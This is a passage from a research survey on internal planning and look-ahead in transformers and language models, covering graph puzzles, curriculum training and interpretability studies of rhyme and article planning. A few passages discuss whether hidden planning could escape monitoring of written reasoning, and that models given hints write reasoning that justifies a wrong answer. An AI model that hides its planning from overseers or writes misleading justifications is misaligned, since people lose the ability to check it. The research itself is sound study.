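| GPT-5.4 | three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

Qwen 3-32B, with 32 billion weights, is about 20,000 times larger than the small transformer and looks two steps further ahead. Larger models mainly improved at handling more branches. The small transformer failed with ten branches even at length three, while every fine-tuned language model could handle ten branches.

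The small transformer first learned to name any neighbour of the source, which brought it to chance level. Then its accuracy on new puzzles either jumped to nearly 100% or never improved, while the network memorised its training puzzles. At length four its accuracy never jumped, even with 32 layers instead of 8. The theorem about doubling suggests that a lack of layers was not the problem, though its construction also needs a network whose width grows with the graph.

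When the small transformer succeeded with three or more branches, its attention concentrated on the edges between the target and the source. When it failed, its attention spread evenly over all the branches. With four or five branches, earlier layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes closer to the source. These patterns are consistent with the model tracing back from the target, but the researchers did not intervene on them, so the evidence is weaker than for the reachable sets.

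A model that had learned the method could use it on longer branches than it had trained on. Qwen 3-32B learned from stars of length five and stayed above chance up to length eight, but it learned nothing when trained directly on length six. In 95% of its mistakes on longer branches, Qwen 2.5-7B named a node that was on the correct branch but too far from the source, as if it had traced back from the target and stopped early.

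Writing out the reasoning removed most of the difficulty. When the researchers trained the language models to write each node while tracing back from the target, the models solved stars of length twenty almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. Each written node requires only one lookup, as in the reversed routes that Bachmann and Nagarajan used. The researchers also removed the written steps one by one, so the small transformer had to do more of the tracing internally. It reached length six with two branches, but still failed at length four with three or more branches.

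The exact limits are uncertain. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that more data might raise its limit. At length five, GPT-4o succeeded with two, three, five and ten branches but failed with four, while Qwen 3-32B succeeded only with four and five. A firm limit on what these models can compute would not produce such a patchy pattern, so chance in training probably plays a part. Fine-tuning was unavailable for GPT-5.4, so seven steps is a lower bound for that model.

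### Why easy problems help with hard ones

These experiments seem to contradict each other. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks did not learn to look ahead, Xu and colleagues' small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and Saparov and colleagues' even smaller one learned to look twenty steps ahead.

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to the mix of training problems. Each extra step in a branch takes one more round of the same computation, so a network that sees short and long branches together can learn the short ones first and then add a round at a time. If every branch has length six, the network gets no benefit from learning fewer than six rounds. Saparov and colleagues mixed all the distances, and even their star-shaped training puzzles varied in length, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan used one length per experiment. Xu and colleagues add that the earlier experiments didn't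 test branches short enough for a network to discover the whole method at once.

Frydenlund had reached a similar explanation a year earlier. In experiments by Michaud and colleagues on parity puzzles, easier tasks also helped a network learn harder ones.

The strongest evidence comes from *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (Huang, Nickell and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned language models to give the next step of a proof immediately, without written reasoning. The proofs used invented words, as in "If Alice is a zorbi, then Alice is a …", and each encoded a graph puzzle. Training began with problems that needed a short look-ahead and moved on to longer ones whenever the model got 98% of recent problems right, while always including easier ones.

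Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many weights as Qwen 3-32B, reached 98% accuracy on problems requiring up to 256 steps of look-ahead. It has only 28 layers, so it can't be following the chain one step per layer. It presumably combines longer stretches, as Saparov and colleagues' networks did.

The comparison models also trained on a mixture of distances, but saw the full range from the start. They reached 98% on problems of up to 128 steps, using 1.25 to 2.27 times as much computation as the models that started with easy problems. At 256 steps they got stuck at about 45%. So training on a mixture is enough for a model to learn quite deep look-ahead, but starting with easy problems takes it further. The increases in look-ahead also have to be small, since training stalled at 128 steps with increments of 64 but reached 256 with increments of 8.

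Progress slowed as training went on, and Huang and colleagues fitted curves to estimate where it would end. For three sizes of the Pythia language model, the estimates were 51 steps at 410 million weights, 82 at 1.4 billion and 235 at 2.8 billion. These are extrapolations, but they suggest that larger models can search further ahead if the training is suitable. Earlier training on ordinary text also helped: with the same amount of computation, Pythia-1.4B reached 63 steps when it had that training and 23 when it started from random weights.

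Xu and colleagues argue that models which can't plan far ahead internally have to write their plans down, where people can monitor them. The low limits in the star experiments are reassuring if so, but they may not hold in ordinary training, where the data usually mixes easy and hard problems of different depths. Look-ahead grows under that condition. However, the longest look-ahead came from a very large number of carefully graded problems with just two branches, which general training may never supply, and progress was slower with three or four branches.

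Models trained in this order also did better than the comparison models outside the invented proofs, on 11 tests of reasoning in natural language, with a gain of 14.3 percentage points on one test of deduction. A model can apparently learn look-ahead from a narrow set of training problems and use it elsewhere.

### Inside transformers trained on trees and mazes

Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, give the clearest account of a network that combines look-ahead with a rule of thumb. They trained a six-layer transformer with 1.2 million weights on 150,000 branching trees of 16 nodes to write the path from the root to a chosen end node. It wrote the correct path for 99.7% of new trees.

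The first layer joins the two nodes of each edge into one representation. It also copies the goal to the position where the network will output its next node. Each later layer can then find the parent of the current node, climbing one level of the tree. A six-layer network can climb at most five levels up from the goal this way.

To test this, the researchers replaced an attention head's output with its output on a different tree, chosen so that the head should have been handling the same node. If they had understood the head correctly, the replacement should not hurt performance, and the network did keep nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five steps.

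For longer paths, the network starts climbing from several nodes at once. It stores the partial paths at positions in the text that it no longer uses for anything else, such as commas, and later joins them. Disrupting these stored pieces had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect at five, and a significant effect on longer ones.

The network also has a fallback heuristic that doesn't use the goal's location. Its last two layers favour children of the current node that have children of their own. This is a sensible guess when the goal is far away, because a path to a distant goal can't pass through a node with no children. A network with one small task can thus look ahead when the goal is within reach and rely partly on a heuristic when it isn't.

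Unlike Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks, this one learned by writing whole paths in the standard way, probably because the problems varied in depth. The goals lie at different distances from the root, and one path may contain several forks at different distances from the goal.

Mazes pose a similar problem on a grid. In *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, tilmanr, rusheb and colleagues (2023) set out to look for search in transformers that solve mazes. In a maze without loops, one wrong turn makes the target unreachable unless the network goes back. The researchers therefore expected a successful network to represent later parts of the route at each fork, but they thought it plausible that small models would not learn to search systematically.

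Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, later examined two transformers with about 19 million weights each, which solved 96.6% and 94.3% of their mazes. They found that the first layer gathers the list of connections into an internal map, with features for individual openings between squares. When they switched one of these features on or off, the network could take a different route, as if the maze had changed. Adding an opening this way worked better than removing one.

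This shows that the network uses a world model, but not how it chooses a route. Later layers use the map of which squares connect, and they could be tracing back from the target, exploring several routes or following some cruder rule.

### Newer models answering at once

The best recent language models can also combine a few remembered facts without writing out the intermediate steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tests them on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 before it can answer radon. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of these two-step questions right and 34% of three-step ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%.

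These questions test multi-step computation more than planning, because there is no choice of route. They also seem harder to extend than graph puzzles. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two, three and four steps. As the number of steps increased, the training data needed grew exponentially and the number of layers needed grew linearly. Saparov and colleagues' networks, by contrast, could double their reach with each layer. The difference may arise because those networks were given the whole graph and could work on all of it in parallel, whereas a model answering from memory may need one fact before it can look up the next.

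Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures progress by how long a task takes people. The length of task that models can complete without written reasoning has been growing about half as fast as an earlier estimate for software tasks with written reasoning, where the length doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the improvement in capabilities since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Internal reasoning is improving too, so limits measured on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

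### Too hard to discover, or not needed?

Training a network only on problems of a single difficult depth is a poor way to get a competent network that doesn't plan. A network that guesses on stars of length six doesn't plan, but it doesn't do the task either. The obvious remedy is to add easier problems, but that teaches networks to look ahead.

Training on problems with short horizons limited one network's look-ahead but did not remove it. Saparov and colleagues also trained a network on ordinary random graphs, most of which require only one or two steps of look-ahead. It solved 99% of new graphs of the same kind. On the specially designed puzzles, it solved 93% of those requiring four steps but only 26% of those requiring five, so it had learned roughly as much look-ahead as its usual problems demanded. The merging of reachable sets still accounted for 99% of the random graphs.

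Useful clues can also make look-ahead unnecessary. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) varied how many edges pointed to each possible answer in a graph puzzle. The number of edges strongly affected the accuracy of models trained to answer directly, which suggests they relied partly on counting nearby edges. It had much less effect on models that did extra rounds of internal computation before answering, and only those models showed signs of representing the intermediate results of a search.

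Researchers design star graphs and balanced puzzles to remove clues like these, so the experiments show what networks do when rules of thumb can't work. Most practical tasks contain at least some clues, so a network may do well on them without looking ahead, but only as long as the clues keep pointing to the right answer.

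## How large must a language model be before it plans its words?

Language models train on almost every kind of text, so their training is far broader than that of a chess or Sokoban network. Models in the same family train on similar text, so researchers can vary size while keeping breadth roughly the same. Most of their experiments test whether a model chooses a word to suit one it will write later, such as a rhyme.

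### Storing information for later

A language model's activations at one token contain some information about tokens several positions ahead. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, considered two explanations. One is pre-caching, in which the model computes something because it will help predict a later token, even though it doesn't help predict the next one. The other is breadcrumbs, in which the model computes only what helps predict the next token, and some of this happens to be useful later too.

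Training can produce pre-caching because a model uses its earlier activations to predict later tokens. An error at a later token normally changes what the model computes at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues blocked this with myopic training, where an error changes only the computation at its own position. Myopic training doesn't reward preparation for later tokens, so the performance gap between a myopic model and an ordinary one shows how much pre-caching helps.

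They first designed a task that is very hard without pre-caching. A small transformer reads a series of random numbers and usually has to repeat the current one. Occasionally it must instead take the sine of each of the previous ten numbers and add up the results. The transformer's two layers can't easily compute ten sines at once, but they can compute one at each position and add them up when necessary. The ordinary network did this even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so about 90% of the sines it stored were never useful. When 30% of positions required the sum, its error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always answers zero.

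Pre-caching helped much less with ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) and measured their loss, which falls as a model gives more probability to the correct next token. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28 and the myopic model 3.40, meaning the myopic model gave the correct token about 11% less probability on average. A model that could see only the current token had a loss of 5.33, so breadcrumbs provided most of the benefit of earlier text.

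The gap grew with size in the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 2.8 billion weights. The researchers retrained these existing models instead of starting from scratch, so the trend may partly reflect how well each size adapted to myopic training. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs explanation for Google's Gemma 2, because the features most useful for predicting tokens up to five positions ahead tended not to be the pre-cached ones.

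How far ahead the information reaches also depends on the text. When Ma and Rui probed models on general text, their probes predicted the token eight positions ahead no better than a guess based on word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found mostly information about nearby tokens in models trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, but much more about distant tokens in models trained to find paths.

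However, a model can plan without pre-caching. Suppose it represents "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". The representation helps predict the very next token, so it counts as a breadcrumb, and myopic training would not discourage it. It also counts as backward planning, because a future word influences the present one. A small gap between ordinary and myopic models is therefore little evidence for or against this kind of planning. The network that stores sines, by contrast, prepares for later positions without representing any future output.

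### The rabbit couplet

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic provided the first direct evidence of this kind of planning in the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhymes. In the example that Nainani and colleagues later repeated with a smaller model, Claude continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for both "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude wrote the second line.

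When Lindsey's team suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The words before the rhyme changed to fit the new ending, since "like a starving" suits an animal but not a habit. The example therefore shows both forward and backward planning over several words.

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce it. Lindsey's team also didn't analyse the last word of the first line, which turned out to matter in other models. Because Anthropic has not disclosed Claude 3.5 Haiku's size, the experiment can't show how large a model has to be before it plans its words.

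### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five open Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. They wrote descriptions of 458 professions and objects, such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and recorded whether each model continued with "a" or "an". The right answer was "a" for 353 of them, so a model that always wrote "a" would be correct 77% of the time.

The two smallest models did that. The models with 4 and 8 billion weights chose "an" in some of the cases that required it, and only the model with 14 billion did so in more than 80% of them. A lack of vocabulary was not the smaller models' main problem, since the models generally produced the intended noun more than 60% of the time when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the correct article.

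Hanna and Ameisen then looked for the mechanism using transcoders, auxiliary networks that split part of a model's computation into interpretable features. In the largest model, features for "accountant" were active at the word "is", and they strengthened other features that promote "an". The "accountant" features seem to be ordinary representations of the word rather than features specific to planning.

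Switching off the planned word's features made the correct article less likely, but only when that article was "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying the strength of these features by five made "an" much more likely, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Boosting random features did not help.

The planned noun apparently influences the article through an intermediate step, by activating features for the right article. Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the "accountant" features promote "an" directly because the two words often occur together. They boosted the "accountant" features while holding the model's other features fixed, so that only the direct influence on the output remained. Holding the other features fixed made the effect much weaker.

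The mid-sized models had an incomplete version of this mechanism. When they failed to write "an", far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model had many active in both cases, while the smallest models rarely had any.

Planning helped here only when the noun needed "an". A model that writes "a" by default is already right for most nouns, and switching off the planned noun's features on those examples made almost no difference. If every noun in the task took "a", a model could do the task perfectly without planning.

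The size at which models succeeded also varied between similar tasks. Models with 8 billion weights or more always chose correctly between "is" and "are" before a number. In Spanish, where the article must match the noun's gender, no model chose the feminine "la" in more than 60% of the cases that required it. Hanna and Ameisen also found few features for the planned noun. They suggest that the Qwen models' weaker Spanish may be the reason.

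They also tested Chinese measure words, which resemble "head" in "three head of cattle". In ten sentences, they replaced the features for the coming noun with those for a different one. The models then produced the measure word for the new noun in 20% to 52% of cases, and larger models generally did so more often. The test is small, but it extends the evidence beyond English grammar.

### Rhyming without preparing the line

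The choice of an article depends on a word that follows almost immediately, so Hanna and Ameisen tested for longer plans by giving the same models 985 first lines of couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time and matched at least the vowel about 80% of the time.

The model mostly rhymed without Claude's kind of planning. It begins the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of the line, features that detect the approaching line break make it attend back to the end of the first line and copy the rhyme sound, which makes rhyming words more likely. Boosting these features early in the line made most of the models rhyme more than two words too soon. Suppressing them reduced rhyming to below 20% in models that had rhymed successfully.

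To check for planning, Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, weakening the original sound and strengthening another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which shows forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line often changed too.

But the words the model wrote when steered towards a new rhyme did not lead up to that rhyme any better than its original words did. The researchers removed the last word of each line and had the model finish it while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about as often after the original words as after the steered ones. The new rhyme therefore affected the line, but it isn't clear that the model built the line towards it.

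The models showed some signs of preparation over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen boosted features like this while the models continued ordinary children's stories. In the 14-billion-parameter model, about 10% of the outputs contained the chosen word, made sense and led up to the word with a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream".

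Writing couplets is one of the clearer cases of a model doing a task moderately well without much planning. Many different lines can end with a word that rhymes, so a model can often succeed with a simple rule for finding a rhyme near the end of the line.

### Where the model keeps the rhyme

Ma and Rui examined where in the text a model stores the rhyme, using 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion weights. In all three families, probes at the line break could read the coming rhyme more clearly in larger models. In Gemma-3, a probe at the line break outperformed one at the first word of the new line by 0.11 in the 1-billion-weight model and by 0.38 in the 27-billion-weight model.

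They then used activation patching to test whether the models rely on this information. They paired prompts whose first lines end in different rhymes, such as "fright" and "fear", and copied the activations at one position, in every layer, from one prompt to the other. The table shows how often the second line then took the rhyme of the prompt the activations came from.

| Model | Activations copied at the last word | Activations copied at the line break |
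|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The high figures for the first line's last word do not by themselves show planning, because replacing the activations there is much like changing the word itself. A model that did not use the rhyme until the end of the second line, and only then retrieved it from this word, would respond the same way. The line break is more informative because it has no sound of its own, so any rhyme stored there must have come from somewhere else before the second line began.

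Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. Copying a single layer's activations there redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of cases. Around layer 30, copying at the last word stopped working just as copying at the line break started to work, as if the model had moved information about the rhyme from one position to the other. Five attention heads carry most of this information. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads copied from the last word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect.

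These figures come from five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at the best layer ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. Ma and Rui measured only the final rhyme, so they tested for forward planning but not for whether Gemma-3-27B builds the line to suit its rhyme.

Size alone can't explain why Gemma-3-27B differs, since Llama-3.1-70B is more than twice as large. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break worked well in only two of the models they tested, Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Gemma2 9B is smaller than several Qwen and Llama models in which it did not work. Something about how Google designed or trained these models probably matters, but nobody has identified it.

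### Why the results differ

Maar and colleagues reported planning in a much wider range of models than Hanna and Ameisen did. They tested 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion weights, including Qwen3, and reported planning in all of them. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the activations at a single position, rather than searching for individual features.

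For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". To test for backward planning, Maar and colleagues took second lines like these, removed the last word, and asked the model to complete them without seeing the first line. In every model, the completions matched the original rhyme more often than chance. Completions of the steered lines matched the new rhyme at similar rates.

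Maar and colleagues used a more sensitive test than Hanna and Ameisen did. They removed the first line, so only the words in the middle could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it completed the line, which could have hidden a small contribution from those words.

But a model can get a positive result in the more sensitive test without much foresight. If a model chooses "light" only as it writes "golden", the word "golden" will still make "light" more likely when the model completes the line again. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads in Gemma2 9B that account for 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only near the end of the second. This fits the short-range planning that Hanna and Ameisen saw in their larger models, and falls well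 short of Claude's preparation of a whole line.

The two teams also judged success differently when testing the choice between "a" and "an". Maar and colleagues steered models between answers such as "an eye" and "a heart", and counted a shift in the proportion of each article as evidence of backward planning. They found such a shift in all 23 models. Hanna and Ameisen required a model to choose "an" correctly without steering. A small model might represent the coming noun strongly enough to make "an" somewhat more likely, but too weakly to overcome its tendency to write "a".

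Maar and colleagues also used easier questions in their tests. They kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models could answer, and put two examples in the prompt, one with "a" and one with "an". Steering a model towards "heart" may also directly promote "a", a possibility that Hanna and Ameisen checked by holding other features fixed.

Maar and colleagues provide better evidence from an arithmetic problem about lost keys, in which the model should continue "Now there" with "are 3". They steered Gemma3 27B towards an answer of 1 before it began to reply. On one prompt, it then wrote "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. When they typed "is" into the prompt instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the number as well as the verb. Across the test questions, however, steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 in only about 9% of cases.

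Maar and colleagues also tested mostly for a less specific kind of plan, in which a model prepares for any word with a given sound, while Claude seemed to prepare for "rabbit" in particular. When they tried to steer models between the individual words "night" and "light", the probability of a given word changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. They suspect that planning for a specific word emerges in larger models.

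The results therefore conflict less than the headlines suggest. Even models with a billion weights adjust their words slightly towards a coming rhyme or answer. Starting at around 8 to 14 billion weights, depending on the task, Qwen-3 models reliably use a planned word to choose the word before it. Of these models, only Claude 3.5 Haiku has been clearly shown to prepare a whole line for a particular word.

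### Programs and stacks of blocks

Code often requires an early symbol to fit a later one. Nainani and colleagues applied their test for planning to Gemma-2-2B, the model that had improvised the rhyme with "habit", using 60 short programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version had solved. It planned in 13 of the tasks and improvised in 11, and the other 36 fitted neither label clearly.

In one task, the program had to sort a list by the second item in each entry, which Python numbers "1" because it counts from zero. Features for "1" were already active when the model was about to write a comma, eight tokens before the number. Suppressing these features made the model close the bracket instead of adding the instruction to sort by that item, and the program failed its test.

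This seems to contradict the finding that planning becomes reliable only in much larger models, but Nainani and colleagues looked for any planning in tasks the model had already solved, while Hanna and Ameisen measured success across a whole task. The test may also produce some false positives. Nainani and colleagues found that some features that passed also promoted unrelated tokens, so suppressing them may disturb more than a plan.

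The base model, which had not gone through instruction tuning (later training to follow requests), solved all 11 tasks on which the tuned model had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which the tuned model had planned. In one failure, the base model had features for both the correct formula and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong one restored the right answer. This suggests that the base model could already plan but sometimes followed a bad plan, though the planning tasks may simply have been harder.

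Nainani and colleagues found no clear rule for when the model plans. It planned on some programming tasks and improvised on very similar ones, and could switch between the two from one token to the next. For these 11 tasks, at least, a small model wrote correct programs with no detectable plan.

Men, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the Future*, studied a task that looks more like conventional planning, in which a model had to rearrange coloured blocks by picking them up and stacking them one at a time. They trained two models with about 7 billion weights, Llama-2-7b-chat and Vicuna-7B, on 567 solved puzzles. The models completed 61% and 63% of the hardest new puzzles, which had six blocks and took six steps.

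For puzzles that a model solved, a probe at the first step could predict the block involved in the sixth step with 51% accuracy, with six possible colours. Accuracy improved as the sixth step came closer. However, the prompt states the final arrangement, so a probe may predict part of the last move from the goal even if the model hasn't planned it.

Men and colleagues also hid all the earlier moves from the model and then revealed one at a time. Revealing only the second move raised the probability of the correct sixth move by 0.24. They interpret this as causal evidence of look-ahead, but earlier moves also indicate where the blocks are now, which would help even a model that chose each move without looking ahead. The experiment shows that the history is useful but provides little evidence about whether the model planned the sixth move in advance.

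### Planning learned piece by piece

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that language models learn to plan for each pattern separately. A model learns a planning mechanism for a pattern if it has enough capacity and the pattern is common enough for the mechanism to reduce the model's loss noticeably. Planning backwards is hard to learn because the model needs both a representation of the future word and a way to prepare for it in each context. Small models first reduce their loss in simpler ways, such as always writing "a".

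This explains why planning appears at different model sizes for different tasks. The circuits also differ. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when the model answers questions. In Qwen-3, an "accountant" feature influences the choice between "a" and "an" through features for "an", while rhymes depend on features that detect the end of the line. The circuits share a general pattern, but a model with one does not necessarily have the others.

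The explanation also complicates Hubinger and colleagues' argument that broad training favours a general search procedure. Language models deal with an enormous range of situations, but these experiments revealed a collection of small mechanisms instead. Choosing an article requires so little look-ahead that a special circuit is probably easier to learn than a general one. The experiments also tested only individual words and rhymes, so they might not reveal a more general procedure used for harder problems.

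If planning is piecemeal, training a model on fewer tasks would not necessarily eliminate it. A model trained only to choose articles before nouns would have more capacity for that task and would encounter the pattern more often. Both should make the planning circuit easier to learn.

Standard next-token training may also weaken the pressure to plan, much as it did in Bachmann and Nagarajan's graph puzzles. If a model fails to predict "an", the training text still supplies the correct "an" before the model predicts "accountant", so the mistake adds to the loss at only one token.

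In reinforcement learning, the model usually has to continue from its own output. If it writes "a" when the best noun needs "an", it must then choose a worse noun or make a grammatical error, either of which may reduce its reward. Hanna and Ameisen therefore expect reinforcement learning to add pressure to plan, and the Sokoban networks did learn to plan when trained this way.

Direct evidence from language models is mixed. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models on their rhyming tests. Hanna and Ameisen found that tuned Qwen-3 models were better at choosing between "is" and "are" before a number, but slightly worse at choosing between "a" and "an". They attribute this to the training data, since later training emphasises mathematics, while the "a" or "an" task resembles ordinary text. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of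 reinforcement learning, because instruction tuning also changes the examples a model learns from.

More capable models may also plan over longer distances than these word tests measure. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers gave models a hint towards a wrong answer. The models often wrote a chain of thought that justified that answer, and more recent reasoning models do this too. This resembles backward planning on a larger scale, since the intended answer shapes the reasoning before it. But the hint supplies the answer, so the model only has to retain it and write reasoning that leads to it.

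Hanna and Ameisen could not examine this behaviour in Qwen-3 because the models they studied performed such tasks too poorly. Their circuit analysis covers models with up to 14 billion parameters, and Ma and Rui's patching experiments cover models with up to 70 billion. Planning mostly grew stronger with size across these ranges, so the absence of long-range plans in these models is only weak evidence that larger ones lack them.

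## What happens when the training examples become fewer or more alike?

Keeping the kind of task fixed and changing only its variety tests the effect of task breadth more directly than comparing language models with Sokoban and chess networks. Those systems differ in too many other ways for a comparison to isolate that effect. The most careful such tests use simple prediction problems, where a network can either recognise a problem from its training or apply a method that works on any problem of the same kind.

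### Stored tasks or a general method

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression, the standard way of fitting a straight line to data. In a simplified version, each problem has a hidden slope. The network is given pairs of x and y and must predict y for a new x. Suppose the only slopes in training were 2 and 5, and a new prompt contains the pairs (1, 3) and (2, 6). A network that relies on stored slopes picks the closer one, 2, and predicts 8 when x is 4. A network that has learned regression estimates a slope close to 3 and predicts about 12.

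Each problem had eight inputs, each with its own hidden weight, plus some random noise. One set of eight weights counted as one task, and a prompt contained up to 16 examples of it. The number of training tasks ranged from a handful to about a million. The examples were always new, so the network could memorise the tasks but not the answers.

Raventós and colleagues compared the network's predictions with two ideal calculations. One assumes the current task is one of the training tasks and averages them according to how well each fits the examples. The other, ridge regression, allows any set of weights.

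With up to about 64 training tasks, the network closely matched the first calculation, doing as well as possible on tasks from its training and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, its performance moved smoothly towards that of ridge regression.

To locate a threshold, the researchers kept the number of tasks fixed and trained on more examples of each. The extra data made the network rely more on the stored tasks when there were few tasks, and behave more like ridge regression when there were many. The effect reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks for the main model, which has eight layers, and between 2,048 and 4,096 for a model with four layers and half the width.

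Surprisingly, the networks above the threshold learned a more general method, even though relying on the stored tasks would have given them a lower training error. The threshold also rose only moderately with the complexity of the problem, roughly doubling each time the number of inputs doubled.

Making the small model deeper or wider raised its threshold, likely because a larger network can store more tasks before it needs a general method. Widening the main model had no effect. Penalising large weights lowered the threshold but also made the predictions worse.

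### Is the change sharp?

Raventós and colleagues expected the smooth change in performance to become a sudden jump if each task had unlimited data. Later studies found that the change can be abrupt, but that where it occurs depends on much more than the number of tasks.

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. A predictor that stores the training tasks fits the training data better, but its description gets longer with every task. For a network trained for N steps on D tasks, they estimate the logarithm of the odds that it behaves like the storing predictor rather than the general one:

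log-odds = γN^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)

Here ΔL is how much lower the storing predictor's error is on the training data, and ΔK is how much more complex that predictor is. The constants γ and α, and a third that scales the complexity, come from fitting the formula to trained networks. As in the formula by Hubinger and colleagues, storing answers is penalised more when there are many tasks, but this formula also includes the effect of training time. The first term grows with N, so longer training favours storing the tasks.

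Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, classification and a task about drawing coloured balls from urns. Its estimates correlated at 0.98 or 0.99 with the networks' measured behaviour. The formula also correctly predicted a rapid switch near the point where the odds are even. This point moves during training, so a network can learn the general method first and stop using it later.

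Raventós and colleagues reported that further training only brings networks trained on many tasks closer to the general method, but in the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues saw such networks drift slowly back towards the stored tasks. Wurgaft's team also found that wider networks relied more on the stored tasks.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, help reconcile these results by looking inside the network. Their tasks are Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain has ten states and its own table of probabilities for moving between them. A two-layer transformer reads a sequence from one chain and predicts the next state.

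The network can predict the next state with either of two circuits. The general circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and uses what came next. The memorising circuit uses the sequence to identify the chain, then retrieves that chain's table from the weights. When the researchers copied the representation that identifies one chain into a run on another, the network predicted the next state from the first chain's table.

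Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds. The first, at about 94 chains, is sharp. They trained 64 networks on 94 chains from different random starting points, and each one either built the general circuit fairly early or did not build it at all in 50,000 steps. The outcome seems to depend on whether a network learns the general circuit or the memorising one first. Slowing down the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold. Giving the network the identity of each chain, which makes memorising faster, raised the threshold about tenfold.

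The second threshold is at about 7,000 chains. Between the two thresholds, a network first generalises and later memorises. Above the second, it probably never memorises, because it lacks the capacity to store so many tables. The 7,000 figure is an extrapolation, since the switch to memorising takes longer and longer as the number of chains approaches it.

Two more theoretical studies describe a less definite boundary. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) predicts a crossover in which the performance gap between familiar and new tasks narrows as the number of tasks grows. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), error on new problems rises during training with 10 tasks and falls steadily with 100, but the study gives only a rough estimate of the number of tasks at which this changes.

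A network near a boundary can therefore contain one circuit or the other, with little in between, even if average performance changes smoothly. But the boundary shifts with the network's size, the length of training and how quickly each circuit forms. A threshold for planning, if one exists, would probably depend on the same factors.

### How far the analogy goes

Learning to do regression from examples is not planning towards a goal, because the network outputs a number that doesn't affect anything that happens afterwards. It has no actions to compare or future states to represent.

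The regression results support one step in Hubinger and colleagues' argument: as situations multiply, training can replace stored answers with a procedure that the network runs on each new input. They don't show that the procedure will be a search. A regression network that stops relying on stored tasks has one obviously good alternative, while a Sokoban network has at least two, planning and rules of thumb that work on most new levels. The threshold number of tasks doesn't carry over either, because regression is a short calculation and a search procedure may take much more training to learn.

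### Fewer mazes and fewer levels

*Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) comes a little closer to planning, because its networks learned to predict what follows from an action. One set of networks learned from videos of 128 mazes and another from videos of 32,000, with 320 million frames in each case. After watching 10,000 steps in a maze, the networks predicted the next image. The researchers scored the predictions in decibels, with higher scores for predictions closer to the real image.

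| Mazes in training | Score in familiar mazes | Score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.0 | 21.5 |
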